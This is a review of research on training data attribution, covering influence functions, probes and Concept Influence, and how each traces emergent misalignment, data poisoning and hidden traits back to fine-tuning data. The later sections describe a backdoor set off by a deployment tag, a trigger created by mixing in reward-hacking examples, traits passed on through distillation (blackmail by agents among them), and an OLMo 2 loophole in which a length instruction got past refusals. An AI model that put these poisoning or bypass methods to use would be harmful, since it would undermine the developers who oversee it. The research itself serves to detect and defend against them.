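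These results seem to contradict Grosse and colleagues, who found EK-FAC more accurate than the dot product. But they measured accuracy against the PBRF, which was derived to describe what influence functions compute. That comparison favours influence functions, so it is a less neutral test than ordinary further training.

### Twelve methods compared

The choice of measure would matter less if different methods picked out the same examples. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models with up to 8 billion weights, each fine-tuned on five datasets. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used embeddings from other models, and three used word overlap.

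Across models and tasks, methods that used the same kind of information agreed to some extent, but those that used different kinds mostly did not. Even among gradient methods, the rankings from the plain dot product and a version with a Hessian correction were almost uncorrelated on average.

In a second test, Schoenegger and Roth trained a simple classifier for each output they wanted to explain. The classifier used the difference between two examples' scores under one method to predict which of the two another method would rank higher. The plain and Hessian-corrected gradients did well on this test. They conclude that these two methods agree on the relative importance of individual examples, even though their full rankings differ.

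A less reassuring explanation is that the classifier can succeed by reversing a ranking, because it learns a separate coefficient for each output, which can be negative. Suppose two methods put 80% of pairs in the same order for half of the outputs, and 80% in the opposite order for the other half. The average correlation is then zero, but the classifier is right 80% of the time. A researcher who used one method in place of the other would often get the ranking backwards.

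The study measured only how much the methods agree, so it doesn't show which method is right. It recommends using a method that needs little compute as a first filter for one that needs more only if both rely on the same kind of information.

### Top-ranked examples as explanations

People can read ten examples but not ten thousand, so tools often show only the top of the ranking. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026), Schoenegger and Roth asked whether the top examples make a good explanation. Their score measures how well a weighted average of the chosen examples' gradients reproduces the gradient of the output:

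score = 10 × log₁₀(squared length of the output's gradient / squared length of the error)

The table shows average scores, in decibels, for sets of ten examples, using three models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights. A score of 0 means the chosen examples do no better than a vector of zeros. LESS is a method based on gradient similarity.

| Examples chosen | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
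| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Least influential | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

For both gradient methods, random examples beat the top-ranked ones by about 20 decibels, and even the least influential examples did better than the top-ranked ones. Simple word overlap beat everything else in the table. Picking a more varied set from the 100 most influential examples improved the gradient methods by only a few decibels.

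The length of the gradients probably explains much of this. The coefficients in the weighted average can't be negative and must sum to 1, so they can't scale down a set of long gradients. If the output's gradient is (1, 0) and the only chosen example has the gradient (10, 0), the two point in the same direction but the score is −19. An example with a gradient of zero would score 0. A score of −22.9 means that the error is about 14 times as long as the output's gradient, so some of the chosen gradients must be very long. Earlier research found that influence functions tend to rank the same few outliers highly for many outputs.

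Schoenegger and Roth also checked the score by training each model for one step on the chosen examples. Among sets that scored above 0, a higher score went with a larger increase in the probability of the original output (a correlation of 0.58), but among sets below 0 the score had almost no relation to the change in probability. Both −22.9 and −2.6 are below 0, so the gap between them is weak evidence that the top-ranked examples supported the output less than random ones did. The gap also doesn't show that the influence estimates were wrong, since an example can influence an output without resembling it. It is safer to conclude that a list of top-ranked examples may explain an output poorly even if the ranking is correct.

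### One passage, two training runs

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single example directly. They trained 32 copies of a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model from scratch, in eight groups of four. The four models in a group had identical weights up to step 199 of 9,536. At step 200, they replaced one of the batch's 256 rows with a different text for each of three models and left the row unchanged for the fourth. The inserted texts contained a 194-token passage about a real musician, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. Training was otherwise identical.

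Fifty steps later, the models had learned the passages. On each of the two readable passages, the model that had seen it had a lower loss than the model that had seen the other, by 0.044 for the real person and 0.039 for the invented one. This held in all eight groups. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference.

For the invented person, the final measurement would probably have detected the early effect if it had lasted. For the real person, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 0.079, nearly twice the size of the early effect, so that result doesn't show that the model forgot the passage.

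The influence formula also predicts a tiny final effect, because the passage was in one of about 2.4 million training rows. The formula doesn't account for when the passage appeared in training. MAGIC's calculation shows how later steps can shrink an early effect, and more than 9,000 steps followed this passage. The experiment tested only one position, near the start of training, so a passage near the end might have a larger final effect.

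The inserted rows made all the altered models drift in a similar way. Speck and Shepard cancelled this out by comparing two altered models with each other. If they had instead compared each altered model with the one that kept the original row, the largest final effect would have been on a passage the model had never seen.

The difference in weights followed the opposite pattern from the difference in behaviour. The distance between an altered model and its unaltered twin was negligible after 50 steps but kept growing, and by the end it was 44% of the distance between two models trained from different random starts. Yet the twins still behaved much alike. Along a straight line between the twins' weights, the loss rose by at most 0.15 on average, compared with 4.9 between models from different starts.

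The final distance was also almost the same for all three inserted texts, including the random characters. A large change in the weights is therefore poor evidence that a model learned anything from an example, and the size of the change is little help in checking whether a model has forgotten a text.

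## Tracing misaligned behaviour and hidden traits to training data

Fine-tuning data is a better place than pretraining data to look for the source of a behaviour. The datasets are small, training ends soon after the model sees them, and the effects can be large, as when training on bad advice in one narrow area makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). Fine-tuning also takes little enough compute that researchers can check their influence scores by removing examples and training the model again.

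### 5,900 pieces of bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues at EleutherAI (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether every example in such a dataset does the same amount of damage. They used three sets of 6,000 examples of wrong advice, one set each about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA on 5,900 examples from one set and kept the other 100 for testing. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each. Some were open-ended, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and others described emergencies, such as a pan of burning oil. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 9, and anything below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the replies were rated aligned. After training on the career advice, about 45% were rated misaligned.

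An influence score requires a gradient for the behaviour, and no single reply represents misalignment in general. Paulo and colleagues therefore combined the gradients of all the sampled replies, weighting each by the reply's score minus the average score of the ten replies to the same question. Suppose two replies score 1 and 7, so their weights are −3 and 3, and their gradients are (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The weighted sum is (0, −3). The first entry might reflect something both replies do, such as writing English or giving advice. It cancels out, leaving only the entry on which the good and bad replies differ.

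The researchers compared this gradient with the gradient of each training example, both with the EK-FAC curvature correction and by plain cosine similarity. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, 12 times for each choice, with different starting values and data orders. The table gives the results for career advice with EK-FAC influence scores.

| 20% of examples removed | Misaligned replies |
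|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | little change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores clearly carry information, since the two influence-based removals ended up almost 15 points apart. But a developer who wants to repair the model would benefit only from the 5-point fall, which leaves most of the misalignment in place. Plain cosine similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC on all three datasets, while ranking examples by loss or length hardly worked.

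WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and replies, labelled every training example unsafe, so the researchers ranked the examples by its confidence in that label. They note that nobody had calibrated this confidence for this purpose and that a better measure of harmfulness may exist.

A second comparison gave WildGuard an easier task. The researchers mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, and WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.9998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). EK-FAC scored 0.917. Yet removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, because EK-FAC's selection contained more of the bad advice whose effects spread to other subjects, despite containing less bad advice overall.

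### Low influence is not harmless

Paulo and colleagues also trained models on only 5% of the data, about 295 examples. Misalignment reached 60% with one selection and 20% with another, while a random 5% produced slightly more misalignment than the full dataset did. The researchers then sorted the examples by influence and trained a separate model on each tenth. Misalignment was about 20 points above the random baseline for the top tenth and 20 points below it for the bottom tenth. It fell fairly steadily in between, so the scores distinguish examples in the middle of the ranking as well as at the extremes.

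Even low-scoring examples can misalign a model, except perhaps for a very small group at the bottom. Training repeatedly on the lowest 1% barely increased misalignment, while training for the same number of steps on the top 1% (59 examples) produced most of the full dataset's effect.

Part of the difference comes from how well the examples teach bad advice. After training on the 20% of examples with the lowest influence scores, the model gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full dataset. The scores therefore measure both how strongly an example teaches the narrow task and how far the behaviour generalises beyond it.

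One of the most influential replies tells an architect who wants to become a data analyst to draw more detailed blueprints. Another tells someone returning to work to explain the gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate every example for wrongness, confidence, potential harm, subtlety and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting by influence did. They say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

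Scores based on half of the questions worked as well as those based on all of them, and scores based on one type of question also predicted misalignment on the other types. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that emergent misalignment depends on weights shared across different kinds of bad advice.

### A ranking for each model

All ten of the other models tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, also became misaligned. In each, removing the most influential fifth led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth, though the gap was sometimes smaller than in OLMo.

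Agreement between models was much lower on which examples mattered. Rankings of the examples from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and some were negative on the career and education advice. These correlations can be misleading because nobody knows the true influence of any example, so Paulo and colleagues also filtered OLMo's data with scores from other models. This usually worked, but less well than using OLMo's own scores.

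Models from the same family were not reliable substitutes either. Influence scores computed on Qwen2.5 14B had only about half the effect on Qwen2.5 7B that the 7B model's own scores had. A developer therefore can't count on computing influence on a convenient model and reusing the ranking for others.

### A concept in place of a reply

Paulo and colleagues used many judged replies because the gradient of a single reply also reflects its incidental content. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. When the researchers grouped the training data by sparse autoencoder features, ordinary influence functions identified groups about legal terms, tax relief and food as influential.

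Concept Influence asks which training data strengthens an idea inside the model, instead of which data makes a particular reply more likely. The researcher chooses a direction v in the activations of one layer, such as a direction for "evil" or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The model's activation a on a test text has the component v · a along that direction. The gradient of this component replaces the gradient of the reply's loss in the influence formula:

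score = −(gradient of v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the example's loss)

The minus sign gives a positive score to examples that increase the concept. The published formula omits it, although the paper's formula for ordinary influence includes it. For the revenge question, this method identified groups about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

### Three shortcuts

Both versions need the gradient of every training example, which is slow. Kowal and colleagues show how successive simplifications lead to two scores that take much less compute.

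They begin by replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. What remains is a dot product of two weight gradients, and each of these passes through a Jacobian, the table of slopes of the activations with respect to the weights. The next simplification replaces the product of the two Jacobians with the identity matrix too. This amounts to assuming that a training step which moves the activation in some direction on the training text moves it in the same direction on the test text. The score is then

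−v · (slope of the example's loss with respect to its activation)

Computing this slope still requires a backward pass. Moving an activation against its slope makes the training response more likely, so Kowal and colleagues replace the slope with the difference between two activations, one for the training response and one for the response the model would have written itself:

projection difference = v · (activation on training response − activation on own response)

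Leaving out the model's own response gives the vector filter, v · (activation on training response), which needs only one forward pass.

The two scores can rank examples differently. If v is (0, 1), consider two examples, A and B. On A, the training response has the activation (2, 3) and the model's own response has (2, 2.5). On B, the activations are (1, 2) and (1, 0), respectively. The vector filter scores A at 3 and B at 2. Projection difference scores A at only 0.5, because the model already responds in much the same way, and B at 2.

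Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence, which is generous. The scores ignore the curvature and the Jacobians, which can change the ranking a great deal. They also replace a slope with a difference between activations, a step justified more by analogy than by calculation. The derivation explains why the scores might work but gives no bound on their error, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

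For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took only 57 seconds and projection difference took 142, while Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

### From wrong sums to "evil"

Kowal and colleagues compared the methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets, each half good and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. A judge model scored how "evil" the replies were from 0 to 100.

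Concept Influence was the best method for filtering on all four datasets. The scores that need less compute were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinion and medical advice data did. On the mathematics data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, and projection difference became less reliable than ordinary influence functions. This makes sense because a wrong sum contains little that would activate a direction for "evil", even if training on wrong sums makes the model more evil.

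The ranking of methods was less clear in other tests. For sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, projection difference worked best on opinions and medical advice. On Llama 3.1 8B, the vector filter did well, and ordinary influence functions did worse than the direction-based methods.

A small subset of the insecure-code dataset, chosen by influence, again did more harm than the full dataset, producing an "evil" score of about 10 compared with about 1.

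The vector filter also worked best on real data. Kowal and colleagues trained a Qwen2 7B base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score but an "evil" score of 0.8. The dataset may have been unusually easy to shrink, since 5% of it was enough to match the instruction-following score from the full set.

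### A loophole in OLMo 2

In those experiments on bad advice and bad code, researchers made the harmful data on purpose. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) instead traces a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. One stage of this model's training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used 378,000 pairs of replies to teach it to prefer the accepted reply in each pair to the rejected one. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Other instructions about length or format had a similar effect, and the fault was stronger in the version with 32 billion weights.

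Goodfire's method uses activations rather than gradients. The researchers found 150 harmful requests that triggered the fault. For each request, they took the average activation on the later model's harmful reply and subtracted the average activation on the earlier model's refusal. They then averaged the 150 differences into a single probe. They also computed the difference between the accepted and rejected replies in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between that difference and the probe. As a check, they added the probe to the earlier model's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction.

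The top-ranked examples were harmful or explicit requests where the accepted reply complied and the rejected one refused. A grading model had chosen the accepted replies, probably favouring some because they followed detailed instructions.

Goodfire then repeated the preference training with altered data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful replies by 63%. Keeping those pairs but swapping the accepted and rejected replies reduced harmful replies by 78% and made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Both changes made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

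Twenty models had written the replies, and the largest reduction, 84%, came from discarding every pair that involved any of four of them. If each model had written an equal share, this would have removed about 37% of the pairs, far more than the 8% removed in the first test, so the larger reduction doesn't show that choosing pairs by source is the better method.

### When each approach wins

When the most data was removed, the probe reduced the fault more than two alternatives did: a language model that rated the toxicity of each reply, and LESS, the gradient-similarity method, which Goodfire adapted to preference pairs. Applying the probe to the full dataset took 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost about $30, compared with 128 hours and $320 for LESS. Using the language model cost $500.

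These figures don't include the search for the 150 requests. Goodfire started with 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 replies to each from each of the two models, both with and without a formatting instruction, for a total of 3.2 million replies. Another model then had to score them all. LESS used the same 150 requests, so comparing it with the probe is fair, but the toxicity judge needed none of this preparation.

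LESS and the judge also did better than the probe at the smallest removal size, so a developer who can spare only a few pairs might prefer one of them. LESS does not use EK-FAC's curvature correction, so its result is weak evidence of how influence functions would have done.

The OLMo 2 fault suited a probe because the training data contained harmful requests with instructions about tone and format, which closely resembled the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues recommend probes when training data and behaviour are similar, and gradients when they are far apart, as with wrong sums and "evil" replies. A probe can also rank data before any fine-tuning, using only the original model. But a developer investigating an unexplained behaviour may not know how similar the training data behind it is, and so which method to choose. Running a probe first, which takes little compute, and retraining on the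 filtered data would at least show whether the probe had missed the cause.

### Changing the lesson

Removing or upweighting training examples does not change their content. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, noted that influence-based selection often barely outperforms random selection in such tests. They asked whether the influence scores identify the wrong examples or reweighting makes poor use of the right ones.

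The second could happen as follows. Suppose an example makes a model 0.2 percentage points more likely to refuse. Deleting the example would lower the chance of refusal by 0.2 points, and doubling its weight would raise it by 0.2. If a rewritten reply to the same prompt would make the model 2 points more likely to refuse, swapping it in would raise the chance by 1.8 points, since the original reply's 0.2 would be lost.

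The main experiments concerned abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Luo and colleagues computed EK-FAC scores on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest scores, and separately the 2.5% with the lowest, and retrained with those examples deleted, doubled in weight or rewritten. Deleting and doubling had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and other weightings did no better. Rewriting the replies to abstain made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to answer anyway made the models abstain less. Both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples.

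Many prompts at both ends of the ranking were borderline unanswerable. One high-scoring example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a refusal as the reply. The researchers also tried selecting examples by their activation along a direction for unanswerable questions. This worked about as well as using the ranking when they rewrote the replies to answer anyway, but much less well when they rewrote them to abstain, probably because many of the selected replies already abstained.

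The table shows part of a second experiment, on safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. "High-influence" examples are those whose scores predicted more refusals. Higher numbers are better.

| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten to refuse | High-influence | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
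| Rewritten to comply | High-influence | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
| Doubled in weight | High-influence | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Deleted | High-influence | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |

Again, rewriting training examples had a larger effect than reweighting them. But on WildJailbreak, using influential examples to teach a model to comply with harmful requests was only slightly more effective than using random ones.

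Luo and colleagues interpret the safer model's lower XSTest score as a sign that it refused too many harmless prompts. That may be right, but the score fell to exactly the same value when they trained the model to comply, and excessive refusal cannot explain that second drop.

These results show that the ranking finds prompts where a different reply would matter, but they don't test the influence formula directly, because a new reply has a new gradient. The approach also requires knowing the right reply, which is easy for refusals and harder for a vague trait. Nobody has yet tested it on emergent misalignment, where the obvious experiment would be to replace the most influential bad advice with good advice.

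### Gradient Atoms

These methods all start with a behaviour that someone has already noticed. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) instead looks for what a dataset teaches without choosing a behaviour in advance. If many examples push the weights in a common direction, that direction may correspond to a behaviour.

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 5,000 varied instructions and responses, using LoRA matrices with 2.2 million weights in total. The method then has four steps:

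1. Compute the gradient of each example.
2. Use EK-FAC to reduce each gradient to 6,800 numbers, dividing by the square root of the curvature so that sharply curved directions don't dominate.
3. Scale every result to the same length and learn a dictionary of 500 directions, called atoms, such that a few atoms add up to roughly the gradient of each example.
4. For each atom, take the 20 examples that use it most and average the cosine similarities between their original gradients. This average is the atom's coherence.

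An example that asks for a grammar correction in a bulleted list might be represented as 0.8 times a grammar atom plus 0.6 times a list atom, with a coefficient of zero for the other 498 atoms.

Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. These five corresponded to short factual questions (0.725), grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting into categories. Atoms grouped examples mostly by task rather than by subject, such as science or history. Some tasks had several atoms, including five for writing code. Most of the remaining atoms were noise or broad mixtures.

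An atom is also a direction in which to change the weights. Rosser added and subtracted each of five atoms at five strengths and counted how often a behaviour appeared in the replies to 100 prompts. The table gives the highest and lowest rates across the ten settings for each atom.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Before (%) | Highest (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
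| Writing code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The result for bulleted lists is striking because the method found that atom without labels and its coherence was among the lowest of the five. Coherence is evidently a poor guide to how much an atom can change behaviour.

The reductions are weaker evidence because a large enough change to the weights can remove a behaviour by damaging the model. At high strengths, the yes-or-no atom made the replies incoherent, and the model that had stopped asking for missing input only answered "Okay." Applying random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to the atoms. The paper's discussion also overstates the reductions by reporting that all five behaviours fell to near zero, when writing code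 fell only to 28%.

The third behaviour, which Rosser calls "refusal", is replying "Please provide the input" when an instruction lacks content, not declining harmful requests. The dataset contained ordinary tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the method would find a rare or harmful behaviour among 5,000 harmless examples.

Kowal and colleagues tried an unsupervised search for a harmful behaviour in a much smaller setting. They trained a 33-million-weight model to write children's stories by default but hostile text when the prompt contained a deployment tag. They then trained dictionaries of features on the model and data before and after this change, and kept the features that appeared only when both the model and the data had changed. They used those features as the concepts in Concept Influence to rank the training data, without using their knowledge of the tag. The harmful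 examples ranked near the top, with an area under the precision–recall curve of up to 0.946.

### Traits passed on through ordinary answers

A trait can be much harder to find when no training example displays it. In distillation, developers train a student model on a teacher model's answers, and the student can pick up the teacher's unwanted traits along with its abilities. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) cites earlier work in which negative emotion, blackmail by agents and political censorship passed from one model to another through distillation. The traits could still spread after researchers removed the documents that obviously displayed them.

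One hypothesis in *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* is that the data left after filtering still best fits the kind of assistant that tends to have the trait being filtered out. If every assistant that would write the remaining answers also tends to have the trait, a student model that learns to write them will probably acquire it too. In that case, removing the obvious examples does little to make another kind of assistant more likely.

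Rosser and colleagues studied how to trace hidden traits to training data, using an artificial case called Phantom Transfer. The setup and figures here come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of their post. A teacher model is told to like Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and then answers ordinary prompts. After a filter removes overt references, a student model trains on the answers and comes to share the preference. In the original Phantom Transfer experiments, this happened even when every answer was paraphrased. The new study used Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student, with 4,000 poisoned answers, each paired with a clean answer to the same prompt from a teacher without the preference.

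The pairs let researchers look for the trait without first specifying what it is. Their method, GradDiff, computes the gradients on the poisoned and clean answers in each pair and subtracts one from the other. As with the judged replies about bad advice, this cancels what the two answers have in common. The difference for a single pair may be mostly noise, but a difference that recurs across thousands of pairs points to something the poisoned answers share.

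GradDiff's labels for the four datasets were US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. The labels from ActDiff, an alternative method, were less clearly related to the four subjects. GradDiff's labels would help an investigator, but they describe themes rather than attitudes. "Soviet history", for example, does not show that the student has come to like Stalin. The "British spelling" label suggests that some of the signal was visible in the answers to a reader who knew what to check for.

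### Swapping poisoned answers for clean ones

Once the trait is known, the researchers can use the same pairs for a second test, replacing chosen poisoned answers with clean ones. To choose which answers to swap, they compared MAGIC, which follows the effect of each example through the whole training run, with a language-model judge, random choice and a new method called SwapMagic. The table gives Barlark's figures for how often the student mentions the subject. The second column is for tests that start from poisoned data, and the third is for tests that start from clean data.

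| Method of choosing answers | After replacing 1% of poisoned answers (%) | After replacing 50% of clean answers with poisoned ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SwapMagic | 31 | 66 |
| MAGIC | 37 | 9 |
| Language-model judge | 54 | 5 |
| Random | 61 | 0 |

The rate was 63% with all the poisoned answers in place, so replacing the right 1% halved it. Including a random half of the poisoned answers had no effect, while including the half that SwapMagic chose produced a slightly higher rate than the full poisoned dataset did. The poisoned answers therefore vary in influence even more than the bad career advice did. The third column also shows that SwapMagic can be used to poison a dataset as well as to clean one.

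Swapping answers generally worked better than deleting them, consistent with what Luo and colleagues found for rewriting. Rosser and colleagues caution that swapping randomly chosen answers also helped, so part of the benefit comes from adding clean data.

They also note that the methods were slow and expensive, and might be hard to apply to the largest models. They describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically favourable test. A developer who distils a real teacher will rarely have an otherwise identical version of that teacher without the unwanted trait. Without that version, there are no clean answers to compare or swap in.

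### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Adding clean data does not always weaken the effect of poisoned data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned replies about 7% of the time after training on these examples alone, roughly as often as before training. The researchers then mixed in clean examples that carried an ordinary instruction, until only 20% of the data was poisoned. The rate of misaligned replies rose to 16% when the prompt included the grading-script instruction, but did not change when it included an ordinary one.

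Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the special instruction always appear together, so training can link the cheating to the task in general. The clean examples contain the task without the instruction or the cheating. Training on the mixture therefore links the cheating to the instruction, which becomes a hidden trigger.

The experiments used small models and purpose-built datasets, but they expose a problem for any method that scores examples one at a time. The influence formula predicts the effect of slightly changing one example's weight while the rest of the data stays fixed. Training on the cheating examples alone had little effect, but training on a larger dataset in which they made up a fifth of the examples created a trigger. A developer could not have predicted that trigger from scores computed on the cheating examples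 alone.
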